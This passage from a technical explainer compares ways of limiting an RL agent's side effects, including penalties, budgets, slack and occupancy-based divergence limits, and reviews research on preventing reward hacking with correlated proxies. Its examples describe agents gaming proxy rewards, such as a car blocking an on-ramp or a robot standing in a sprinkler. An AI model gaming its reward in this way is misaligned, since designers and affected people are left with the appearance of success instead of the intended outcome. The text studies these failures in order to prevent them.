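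The problem can be worse than a choice between two extremes. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring task with three places. The agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two target regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a third place between them. From the middle it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the middle. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the task exactly.

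A weighted reward gives 1 per step in the middle and λ₁ or λ₂ per step in the two regions. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent settles in the region with that weight and never leaves. If both weights equal 1, every policy is optimal, including those that ignore one region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every solution of a constrained problem is among the optimal policies at the best multipliers, but here all policies are optimal at those multipliers, so the result doesn't rule any out.

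### Mixing policies, and the reward hypothesis

The corners of the set of occupancy measures belong to deterministic policies. With J budgets, the optimum can always be a mixture of at most J + 1 of these policies. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) extends this result from discounted problems to a class of undiscounted ones. In a finite MDP, the occupancy measures form a polytope, and each budget cuts it with a flat surface. An optimum can be found at a corner of what remains, and that corner lies on a face of the original polytope with at most J dimensions. Any point on such a face is a weighted average of at most J + 1 of the face's corners.

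In the vase room, each of the two policies in the mixture is also optimal for some fixed penalty. We can therefore find both policies by varying the penalty, but not the proportions in which to mix them.

Randomising adds only 0.009 to the return in the vase room, but it can add much more in other problems. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states in which only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay and get nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the main reward and subtracts 1 from a second reward. An agent that starts on the right gets 1 on both. The second reward must not be negative on average. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.51, always moving misses this limit by 0.02, so the best deterministic policy never moves and has a return of 0.49. A policy that moves in 96% of starts on the left meets the limit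 and has a return of 0.98.

This matters for the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's proposal that maximising the expected total of a single reward signal can capture every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, under some assumptions about what the hypothesis means, it holds exactly when preferences satisfy five axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that four of these are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility. One of the four, independence, implies that a coin toss between two options is never better than both. A designer with a budget of 0.09 violates independence by preferring the 10% policy both to always going long, which has a lower return, and to always going short, which is over budget.

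Budgets are one of several kinds of task that a single reward cannot always express. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derive conditions under which a single reward can express a task with several objectives, and find that most such tasks do not meet them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also proves that some tasks have no suitable reward, but gives efficient algorithms for finding one when it exists.

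The negative results concern a fixed reward on the original states. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid them by adding the multipliers to the state, where they record how far the agent has fallen short of each requirement. A region's weight rises as the agent neglects it, until the agent switches policy. In a larger version with four regions and requirements of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, the agent met every requirement in all 100 test runs.

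If a robot repeats the vase task with a new vase each time, λ rises after each run that breaks the vase, in proportion to the excess over the budget, 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81. After a run that spares the vase, λ falls in proportion to the unused 0.09. Nine intact vases therefore offset one broken vase, so in the long run the robot deliberately breaks every tenth vase, on a predictable schedule rather than at random.

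If the designer objects to the breakage itself, the expected total is the wrong quantity to limit. A budget of 0.09 on the cost of every run would forbid the short way, since a run that takes it costs 0.9. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows why randomising cannot evade a limit that must hold at every step. Mixing a harmful action with a safe one brings the current average within the limit, but the violation reappears on the branch where the agent takes the harmful action. To enforce such limits through the reward, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* adds accumulated costs to the state and penalises only runs that break the limit.

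A fixed penalty cannot select the 10% policy, but this is a weak argument against using penalties for side effects, because few designers would want that policy. The difficulty of choosing λ is a stronger argument.

### Choosing λ or ε

The multiplier λ has to convert units of harm into units of reward. If the designer rescales the reward by a factor of 10, λ must change by the same factor to keep the agent's behaviour the same, but the budget ε can stay as it is. If the designer rescales the impact cost, both must change. Lindner and colleagues mention this conversion, and also suggest that a designer could use λ to communicate a limit, by treating it as the multiplier of an implied constraint. But to find the limit that a given λ implies, the designer has to work out what the agent will do. Paternain and colleagues argue that choosing the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem,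 and that stating the limits directly is often much simpler.

That advantage depends on what the cost measures. A budget of 0.09 on the broken vase can be read as a probability, but the same number has no plain meaning as a budget on the average loss of reachability or on changes in 30 random auxiliary values. To set such a budget, the designer would have to run the planner and look at the behaviour, just as with a penalty.

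A common way to tune a penalty is to start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that with a fixed step size this can jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour, and cite earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein on how small the useful range can be. In the vase room, with c = 1 for the broken goal, the range is generous, because any λ above 0.1 works. With the relative reachability cost from the previous section and the start as baseline, it is empty. Both goal states then have a cost of 0.75 and the corridor 0.5, so the totals are:

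| Policy | Return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 |
| Long way | 0.81 | 0.6525 |
| Short way | 0.90 | 0.675 |

The robot waits forever when λ is above 1.33 and breaks the vase when λ is below it. No value of λ makes it take the long way. A budget fails too, because a mix of waiting and taking the short way gives a higher return than the long way at the same cost. Both methods fail because the two routes have nearly the same cost.

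Lindner and colleagues expect a similar problem wherever small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. If moving around changes the future as much as damage does, a high λ stops the agent from acting, and a low λ leaves the damage almost unpunished. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts consequences more accurately, because it detects more of these changes.

Evidence from trained systems also suggests that weights are hard to set. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026), a model predicted loan defaults under a penalty for unequal treatment of groups. Small increases in the penalty's weight often made it predict that everyone would default, or that no one would. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested nine weights between 0 and 1 for a penalty on lava visits in a gridworld. When the algorithm combined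 the reward and penalties before computing its training signal, the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, already cut lava visits to nearly the minimum. When it computed a separate signal for each and then combined the signals, agents reached the goal more often, but adding a penalty on battery use made them visit lava more at weights up to 0.5. The effect of a given weight therefore depended on the training method.

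A designer who knows one safe policy can at least bound the price. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) derives the bound in a related setting. If the safe policy's cost is below the budget by a margin m, then

λ* ≤ (P(ε) − return of the safe policy) / m

In the vase room, the long way has a margin of 0.09, and the bound is (0.819 − 0.81)/0.09 = 0.1, which is exact. If the designer knows only that returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 1/0.09, or about 11. Any λ above the bound keeps the agent within the budget, because increasing λ never increases how much of the budget the agent's best policy uses, but such a λ may also keep the agent from doing anything useful.

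Another kind of penalty is much less sensitive to its weight. Wolf and colleagues charge only for the excess over a budget, and square it. Applied to the vase, with a weight w, the robot maximises

0.81 + 0.09p − w · max(0.9p − 0.09, 0)²

At the optimum, the excess over the budget is 0.05/w. A weight of 10 gives p = 0.106 and a weight of 100 gives p = 0.1006, so even a rough choice of w gives nearly the same policy as the budget. Wolf and colleagues used the method to make agents behave in varied ways under safety limits. In a gridworld, once the agent met the limit, increasing the weight by several orders of magnitude barely changed the variety of behaviour, although training took longer with larger weights. The method still requires a budget, and the penalty is no longer linear in d.

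### Putting the task first

A third option is to ask how much of the task's return the designer would give up to avoid side effects. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, rank the task above side effects and allow a fixed loss on the task, called the slack. They reject a weighted sum because task and harm may have different units, such as the time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug, and because it offers no guarantee on task performance. In terms of occupancy, with J* as the best possible return, the problem is to

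minimise ⟨d,c⟩ subject to ⟨d,r⟩ ≥ J* − slack

together with the flow constraints. This is the budget problem with the two totals exchanged. In the vase room J* is 0.9. A slack of 0.09 lets the robot spare the vase in every run, and a slack of 0.081 gives p = 0.1. With no slack at all, side effects only break ties between equally good policies, and a small enough λ has the same effect in a finite MDP.

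Saisubramanian and colleagues find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task once normally and once with every harmful action disabled. The slack is the difference in return, here 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. If the second problem has no solution, the slack is infinite and the user has to choose a value instead.

In each state, their planner discards every action that loses more than (1−γ) times the slack, rather than solving the linear program above. This keeps the total loss within the limit but can be far too strict. The long way loses all 0.09 in one decision, so by the published formula the planner would permit it only with a slack of at least 0.9, ten times the minimum just computed. The linear program avoids this problem because it limits only the total loss.

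A slack also has a drawback, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent will use all of it for even a tiny reduction in harm. In their example, an agent gives up half its return to avoid side effects completely, although giving up a quarter would have left a penalty of only three units. They restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

The tests used box-pushing and simulated driving, where the agent first had to learn which actions cause side effects. A weighted penalty did poorly with a learned model of the side effects. With a perfect model it did much better, and sometimes came close to an agent that knew all the side effects in advance. The results therefore give more evidence about learning side effects than about whether ranking is better than weighting.

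### When the task changes

The three approaches respond differently when the environment changes and the designer keeps the same parameter values. The table shows how often the robot deliberately takes the short way from the start state, with λ = 0.2, a budget of 0.09 and a slack of 0.09.

| Change to the vase room | Penalty | Budget | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 10% | Never |
| Long way reaches the goal at step 5 | Always | 10% | 71% |
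| Goal reward rises from 1 to 3 | Always | 10% | 67% |
| Half of all runs begin in the corridor | Never | 20% | Never |
| Long way has a 1% risk of breaking the vase | Never | 9% | Never |

The penalty stops protecting the vase once the detour is long enough or the reward high enough. With a five-step detour, taking the short route increases the return by 0.31, and the multiplier would have to exceed 0.34 to prevent it. If the reward has increased, whether this is a failure depends on why. If the goal has really become three times as important, breaking a vase for it may be right, and a budget that doesn't adjust to the stakes is too inflexible, as it is when it rules out the omelette. If someone has only changed the units of the reward, the agent breaks the vase even though the goal is no more important than before.

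Under a budget, the best action in a state can depend on things that should not matter, such as how many other runs begin beyond the vase. A fixed penalty avoids this because the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, in which the best action in a state does not depend on where other runs begin.

The designer needs to know something different for each approach. Setting a budget requires knowing how much total harm is acceptable and having some idea of how much is unavoidable. Setting a slack requires an acceptable loss on the task, which a user may find easier to state, perhaps as a percentage. Setting the multiplier λ requires a rate of exchange between harm and task performance. If the designer knows this rate, for example because the vase and the robot's time have known prices, the penalty is the natural choice and λ does not need to imply any particular budget. If the rate is only a guess,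 its consequences depend on details of the environment that the designer may not know.

### Unavoidable harm and unused budget

A problem with a fixed penalty always has a solution, because some policy has the highest penalised return, but a problem with a budget may have none. If every policy exceeds the budget ε, raising λ lowers g(λ) without limit, so no finite λ represents the budget. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) notes the equivalent result for a minimisation problem.

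The last row of the table is the earlier case in which a zero budget kept the robot waiting forever and a looser one led to deliberate breakage. With a penalty, the robot takes the long way for any λ between about 0.101 and 90. In that range, the penalty for accidental breakage, 0.009λ, is too small to stop the robot, while the penalty for deliberate breakage, 0.9λ, is large enough to deter it. A designer who knows the right multiplier only to within a factor of a hundred could still get the right behaviour here.

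A penalty also discourages harm that a budget would permit. Suppose the budget is 1, so that it never binds, and a new door makes the long way as quick as the short one. Both routes now have a return of 0.9 and satisfy the limit, so they are equally good solutions to the linear program. With any positive λ, the route that spares the vase is better. If the short way were even slightly quicker, a robot following the program's solution would break the vase in every run, while a penalised robot would do so only if the time saved increased its return by more than the penalty.

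A designer can use both a penalty and a budget by maximising ⟨d, r − λc⟩ subject to ⟨d,c⟩ ≤ ε, which is still a linear program. With λ = 0.2 and a budget of 0.09, the robot never breaks the vase in the original room. When the detour grows to five steps, it breaks the vase in 10% of runs instead of all of them. The designer has to choose two numbers, λ and ε, instead of one, and the program can still be infeasible.

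## Limiting the distance from a baseline policy's occupancy

Every cost vector so far required the designer to decide beforehand what counts as impact, be it broken vases, lost reachability or changes in auxiliary values. A designer who has a policy they trust, such as one that imitates careful people, can instead limit how far the agent's occupancy measure departs from that policy's. The limit covers every state in the model, so the designer doesn't have to list the features that matter.

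Let d_base be the occupancy measure of this baseline policy. In the vase room, suppose the baseline takes the short way with probability 0.1 and the long way otherwise. This is the third policy in the first section's table, and it spends 0.09 of its time in the broken goal. As before, p is the probability that the robot takes the short way.

### Capping the density ratio

The simplest limit caps the ratio of the two occupancies:

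d(s,a) ≤ d_base(s,a) / q, for every state s and action a

Here q is a number between 0 and 1. With q = 0.5, the agent may spend at most twice as much time on any state-action pair as the baseline does. The planner can compute d_base in advance, so each of these inequalities is linear. The program always has a solution because the baseline policy satisfies every inequality.

In the vase room with q = 0.5, the cap on the broken goal requires 0.9p ≤ 0.18, so p can be at most 0.2. The robot never waits, because the baseline never does. The robot breaks the vase twice as often as the baseline, and its return rises from 0.819 to 0.828.

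The cap bounds every non-negative impact cost at once. Multiplying each inequality by c(s,a) and adding them up gives

⟨d,c⟩ ≤ ⟨d_base,c⟩ / q

This holds even for costs that nobody has written down. If the baseline's expected cost from some unforeseen kind of accident is 0.0001, an agent with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most 0.01. Conversely, a policy that satisfies this inequality for every non-negative c also satisfies the cap, because c can be 1 on a single pair and 0 elsewhere.

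The cap gives some protection even if the model omits the vase. Without the vase, the two goal states merge, and the locked-feature method sends the robot the short way in every run. Under the cap, d(start, short) still cannot exceed 0.02, so p is at most 0.2. This protection exists because the baseline rarely takes the action that breaks the vase. A cap on state occupancies alone would not help, because the baseline already spends 0.819 of its time in the merged goal.

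Changes that the robot did not cause are also less of a problem with this limit. A constraint of zero occupancy on broken-vase states could not be met when a cat could break the vase, but the baseline's occupancy already includes the vases that the cat breaks. If the baseline never shuts the cat out, the limit may also prevent the robot from doing so.

The drawback is that the agent can never do anything the baseline never does. If the baseline always took the short way, the corridor would have zero occupancy, so the robot could never spare the vase. Several of the impact penalties use doing nothing as their baseline, but that would be useless here because the robot could never leave the start state.

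Jessica Taylor's quantilizers apply the same cap to the probabilities of actions. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, motivates them with an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by expected return, keeps the best ones up to a share q of the baseline's total probability, and picks among them in proportion to the probability kept for each. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline. In the vase room with q = 0.5, the quantilizer keeps the 0.1 on the short way and 0.4 of the 0.9 on the long way, so it takes the short way with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, as the linear program does.

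The two methods differ over many steps. If an agent quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.5, a sequence of ten unusual actions can become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as under the baseline. A cap on occupancy lets the agent spend at most twice as much time as the baseline in the state that sequence leads to. Quantilizing once, over whole plans, would also prevent the factors from multiplying.

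### Total variation, KL and χ²

Other limits add up the differences between the two occupancy measures. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ_s | d(s) − d_base(s) |

Adding a variable u(s) for each state makes the constraint linear despite its absolute values. The program requires u(s) to be at least as large as both d(s) − d_base(s) and d_base(s) − d(s), and limits ½ Σ_s u(s). The same construction works for state-action pairs.

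A total variation limit restricts how much time the agent reallocates, regardless of which states that time goes to. If the baseline never breaks the vase, the density-ratio cap requires p = 0 for any q, whereas a total variation limit of 0.09 allows p = 0.1. Total variation therefore suits tasks that require visiting new states, but it offers little protection when even a short stay in a new state is disastrous.

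The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the χ² (chi-squared) divergence depend on ratios:

KL = Σ_s d(s) log( d(s) / d_base(s) )

χ² = Σ_s ( d(s) − d_base(s) )² / d_base(s)

Both are convex in d but not linear. A convex solver can still find the best policy within such a limit, but no fixed cost vector reproduces the limit, for the same reason as with the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the first section.

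The table compares four policies with the baseline that breaks the vase one time in ten. It uses state occupancies and natural logarithms.

| Short way taken | Largest ratio d/d_base | Total variation | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 10% (baseline) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.09 | 0.040 | 0.1 |
| Always | 10 | 0.81 | 2.07 | 8.1 |

For these policies the χ² divergence is 10(p − 0.1)², so it is the same whether the robot never breaks the vase or breaks it twice as often as the baseline does. The same is true of total variation. KL is worse, because a limit slightly too tight to let the robot always spare the vase would still let it break the vase in 26% of runs.

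The density-ratio cap does not have this problem in the vase room. A robot that spares the vase spends slightly more time in states where the baseline already spends most of its time, so the largest ratio is only 1.11, which any q up to 0.9 allows.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the χ² divergence to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward it receives (the proxy reward) but badly on what the designer wants (the true reward).

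Their definition of a reasonable proxy depends on the baseline policy, because the proxy and the true reward must have a positive correlation ρ over state-action pairs sampled from d_base. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises such a proxy and gets a lower true return than the baseline. In their traffic example, a few automated cars share a road with human drivers, and the designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. The two goals are correlated in normal driving, but an agent that maximises average speed stops a car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows freely while everyone behind that car is trapped.

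This definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount in states the baseline never visits. It also covers rewards learned from human ratings. If the learned reward's mean squared error under the baseline is at most a fraction e of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the two rewards is at least 1 − e.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the true return. Let σ_true and σ_proxy be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the baseline, and let ΔJ be a policy's gain in return over the baseline. If the policy visits only state-action pairs that the baseline also visits, then

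ΔJ_true / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) [ ΔJ_proxy / σ_proxy − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ]

The proof scales both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline, then splits the proxy into ρ times the true reward and a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy from d_base to d can shift the average of any function by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest is ρ times the true gain.

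The same inequality bounds any impact cost, so a χ² limit also restricts side effects that nobody has listed. For the broken vase, the expected cost can differ from the baseline's by at most 0.905|p − 0.1|, and the actual difference is 0.9|p − 0.1|.

To make the lower bound as high as possible, the agent maximises

J_proxy − λ √χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − ρ²)

The better the proxy, the less the agent has to stay near the baseline. In the vase room, suppose the robot's usual reward is the proxy and the true reward is 1 in the intact goal and 0 elsewhere. The correlation under the baseline is 0.77. Always taking the short way gives a true return of 0, compared with 0.729 for the baseline, so it is a case of reward hacking. The formula gives λ = 0.245, and the robot maximises

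0.81 + 0.09p − 0.245 × 3.16 |p − 0.1|

The maximum is at p = 0.1, so the robot copies the baseline. This prevents the reward hacking, but the robot still breaks the vase one time in ten. Never breaking it would raise the true return to 0.81, but that policy has a lower proxy return and a positive divergence, so it scores lower than the baseline for every λ above zero.

Because of the square root, the penalty grows linearly on either side of the baseline, so the robot's behaviour changes abruptly at λ = 0.0285. Above this value the robot copies the baseline, and below it the robot breaks the vase in every run. If the penalty were χ² itself, the optimum would be p = 0.1 + 0.0045/λ, capped at 1, and the behaviour would change gradually with λ.

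Maximising the bound never makes the true return worse than the baseline's, but it may not improve on it. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every ρ between 0 and 1 there is an MDP in which some policy beats the baseline on both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero. They also show that for every ρ there is an MDP in which the bound rises above zero and the policy that maximises it is optimal for the true reward. They give no general condition that separates the two cases and use experiments to show that improvement is often possible.

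### Why occupancies and not actions

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually add a similar penalty, based on the KL divergence between the new model's responses and the original model's. This penalty compares the probabilities of actions. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, an earlier version of the work, objects that some actions affect the agent's state far more than others.

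Suppose a robot works beside a vase for a long time, with γ = 0.99. At each step, the baseline has a 1% chance of knocking the vase over, and a second policy has a 2% chance. Their actions hardly differ, with a KL divergence of 0.0013 when averaged over the second policy's occupancy. But the vase is intact in only 34% of the second policy's occupancy, compared with 50% of the baseline's, and the KL divergence between the state occupancies is 0.057. With γ = 0.999 and probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the divergence between the actions falls by a factor of ten, while the divergence between the occupancies barely changes.

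Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction like this to prove a result about penalties that increase with the average divergence between action probabilities, for a broad family of divergences that includes KL and χ². For any such penalty and any correlation ρ between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which some policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower true return than the baseline. Their medical example is a controller that gives a simulated diabetes patient slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step, until the patient's blood glucose is far outside the healthy range.

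For a chatbot that gives a single response to a prompt, the two methods are equivalent, because the response does not affect any later state. The two KL divergences are also equal if one treats each token as an action, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the methods to differ for language models trained over several turns of conversation or with tools.

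### Estimating the divergence

In a large environment, nobody can list d and d_base. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate their ratio with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the baseline's. Its output h(s,a) minimises the average of log(1 + e^−h) over the agent's pairs plus the average of log(1 + e^h) over the baseline's. The minimum is at

h(s,a) = log( d(s,a) / d_base(s,a) )

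The average of e^h − 1 over the agent's pairs is then an estimate of χ². Their algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), repeats four steps. It collects runs from both policies, trains the discriminator, replaces the reward with

R_proxy(s,a) − (λ/√χ²) e^h(s,a)

and updates the policy with a standard reinforcement learning method. At each round, the second term is an ordinary impact cost. It has to be recomputed as the policy changes, which is the practical consequence of a limit that is convex but not linear.

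The exponential makes training unstable. Laidlaw and colleagues clip the extra term and drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate χ². Without clipping, numerical errors stopped training, but making the clipping range ten times wider or narrower changed little.

### Results by environment

They tested ORPO in five environments with known flaws in the proxy:

- **Traffic:** the proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute.
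- **Pandemic:** the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- **Glucose:** the agent gives insulin, and the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- **Tomatoes:** in a small gridworld, the robot should water tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes them all appear watered.
- **Chatbot:** a small model of human preferences serves as the proxy, and a larger one as the true reward.

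The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The χ² penalty columns use the best weight that Laidlaw and colleagues found, and the occupancy column uses state-action pairs.

| Environment | Baseline | Proxy alone | χ² on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
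| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same method | not tested |

Optimising the proxy alone led to reward hacking in every environment. The occupancy penalty outperformed the action penalty in all four environments where the two penalties differ, and in the glucose and pandemic environments the action penalty gave essentially no improvement on the baseline. In the traffic and glucose environments, the occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the baseline and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic environment, the best variant, a KL penalty on state occupancy, closed only 21%.

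For the chatbot, χ² did slightly better than the usual KL penalty and was more reliable. Across the five χ² runs, a judge model picked the trained chatbot's responses over the original's in 52.0% to 54.0% of cases. The KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one ended in reward hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weights using the true reward, which a designer usually cannot do. The results depend heavily on this choice. In the traffic environment, reducing the weight on the χ² occupancy penalty from 0.00004 to 0.00001 changed the median true reward from −1,150 to −54,350. In the glucose environment, the best weight was 0.01, and at 0.05 the agent did worse than the baseline policy.

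### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. They consider every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy under the baseline and a fixed mean and standard deviation there. With J now the return on a proxy scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline, the agent maximises

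ρJ − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − J²)

The first term is the part of the true reward that the correlation guarantees. The second is the most that an adversary can take away by choosing the rest of the true reward. J² is subtracted because the adversary can use only the part of the departure from the baseline that is uncorrelated with the proxy.

This bound is tighter than the earlier one. When the vase robot always takes the short way, its true return falls by 1.64 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula bounds the fall at 2.08, and Liu and colleagues' formula bounds it at 1.65. But the robust policy in the vase room is again the baseline, so it still breaks the vase one time in ten.

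Liu and colleagues also found that the original implementation of ORPO updated the discriminator only a few times per round, which made the estimated ratios inaccurate. In the traffic environment, ORPO agents spent 0.038% of their time on state-action pairs that the baseline never visited, so the true divergence is infinite and the lower bound does not apply. Training the discriminator more halved this share, and the robust method reduced it to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated ratios shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples, up to the accuracy that the network allows.

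The robust method did far better against the worst-case reward, as expected from its objective. In traffic, its worst-case return was −268 standard deviations, compared with about −19,600 for ORPO. Returns this low are possible because a reward function can assign an enormous loss to a pair that the baseline almost never visits and still keep the required correlation. Few such functions plausibly describe what a designer wants.

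ORPO achieved a higher true reward than the robust method in the traffic (−666 against −750), tomato and chatbot environments, but a lower one in the glucose and pandemic environments. In the pandemic environment, the robust method scored −11.01 and ORPO scored −12.84, below the baseline's −12.01. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported that ORPO improved on the baseline there, so its success in that environment seems to depend on the details of training.

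To exclude implausible rewards, a second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with non-negative weights. It raised the pandemic score to −9.90, and it also shows which features an adversary would exploit. However, someone again has to list the features. When Liu and colleagues tested this version on features that the agent had not seen in training, the worst-case return fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in traffic and from 0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic.

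Both methods also need a value for ρ, and there is no established way to choose it. Liu and colleagues trained the robust method in traffic with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and it beat the baseline on the true reward only at 0.3 and 0.4. They suggest estimating ρ from a sample of states with known true rewards, or minimising the largest regret over all values of ρ.

### When no weight favours the intended policy

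Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, question whether a suitable weight exists. In four gridworlds, they separately trained a reference policy in a safe version of the environment where hacking was impossible, a hacking policy on the flawed reward, and an intended policy on the true reward. They then checked whether any λ > 0 would rank the intended policy above both others on J − λD, where J is the return on the flawed reward and D is the divergence from the reference, either √χ² or KL.

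The subscripts O, H and F denote the intended policy, the hacking policy and the reference. The intended policy beats the reference if λ < (J_O − J_F)/D_O. If the hacking policy is further from the reference than the intended policy is, the intended policy beats it when λ > (J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O). A suitable weight λ exists only if these two ranges overlap. If the hacking policy has the higher return and is no further from the reference, no positive weight makes the intended policy beat it.

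Opryshko and colleagues made the policies random in two ways. The softmax versions favour actions with higher estimated values, and the ε-greedy versions take a random action 5% of the time and the best action otherwise. The table shows the share of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed.

| Policies and divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
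| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With softmax policies, no weight worked in any run in three of the four gridworlds. The vase room would also fail the test with the 10% policy as the reference. The intended policy, which never breaks the vase, has a proxy return of 0.81, below the reference's 0.819, so the first condition rules out every positive λ.

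A score of 0% means that the objective never ranks this intended policy first among the three. Opryshko and colleagues did not train any agents on the objective, so the score does not show that a trained agent would hack the reward. The best policy for the objective could be a fourth one that improves on the reference without matching the intended policy. A high score also does not show that training would find the intended policy, and a weight that works in one run may fail in another. The results depend heavily on how the policies randomise. In the absent-supervisor gridworld, the score for √χ² falls from 100% to 40% when ε-greedy policies replace softmax ones.

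The effect of the limit depends heavily on the choice of baseline. For their own tomato experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and added a 10% chance of a random action, so good behaviour was close to the baseline. Opryshko and colleagues used a baseline that had stopped learning before it was exposed to the full environment, so the intended policy could be much further away.

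Their alternative does not use a reference policy. Before the agent learns from a new experience whose reward it did not predict, it forecasts how its policy would develop with and without that experience. It discards the experience if the policy trained without it scores higher on the agent's current value estimates. The method matched agents trained on the true reward in all seven test environments, but it needs initial data free of hacking, so it also relies on examples of acceptable behaviour.

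### Reward hacking and side effects

Preventing reward hacking and limiting side effects are different aims. The robot that stands in the sprinkler hacks its reward but damages nothing. An agent can also cause more side effects without hacking its reward. Suppose the designer values reaching the goal at 1 if the vase is intact and at 0.95 if it is broken. Always taking the short way breaks the vase in every run, but its true return is 0.855, compared with 0.8145 for the baseline, so it is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

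The two goals also require different baselines. Preventing reward hacking only requires a policy under which the proxy tracks the true reward, even if that policy performs poorly. To limit side effects, the baseline must cause few of them, because the constraint allows the agent to reproduce any damage the baseline does. This includes people's accidents if the baseline imitates people, and a density-ratio cap allows up to 1/q times as much damage as the baseline causes.

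Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constrained reinforcement learning merely shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. Using a baseline shifts it again, to finding a policy that is both safe and close to the behaviour the task requires. A designer who knows some of the side effects to avoid can penalise those and also limit the distance from a baseline. With a density-ratio cap of q = 0.5 and a penalty of 0.2 on the broken goal, the problem is still a linear program. The robot never breaks the vase, and its expected damage from side effects that nobody listed is at most twice the baseline's.

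## What occupancy constraints cannot distinguish

Budgets, density-ratio caps and divergence limits are all conditions on the occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore satisfy the same limits, linear or not, even if they differ in other ways.

Two policies with the same state-action occupancy can produce very different trajectories. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, and at every step it can stay or switch rooms. Under a one-toss policy, it tosses a coin at the start and then either always stays or always switches. Under an every-step policy, it tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to stay or switch. Under both policies, each of the four state-action pairs has probability 0.25 at every step, so its occupancy is 0.25 for any γ. Yet half the runs of the one-toss policy never leave the starting room, while the every-step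 policy visits both rooms with probability 1.

This matters if one room is muddy and the robot leaves tracks when it crosses from there into the other. The one-toss policy leaves tracks in half of runs and the every-step policy in nearly all. Penalizing crossings out of the muddy room does not distinguish the policies, because both have the same expected discounted number of them.

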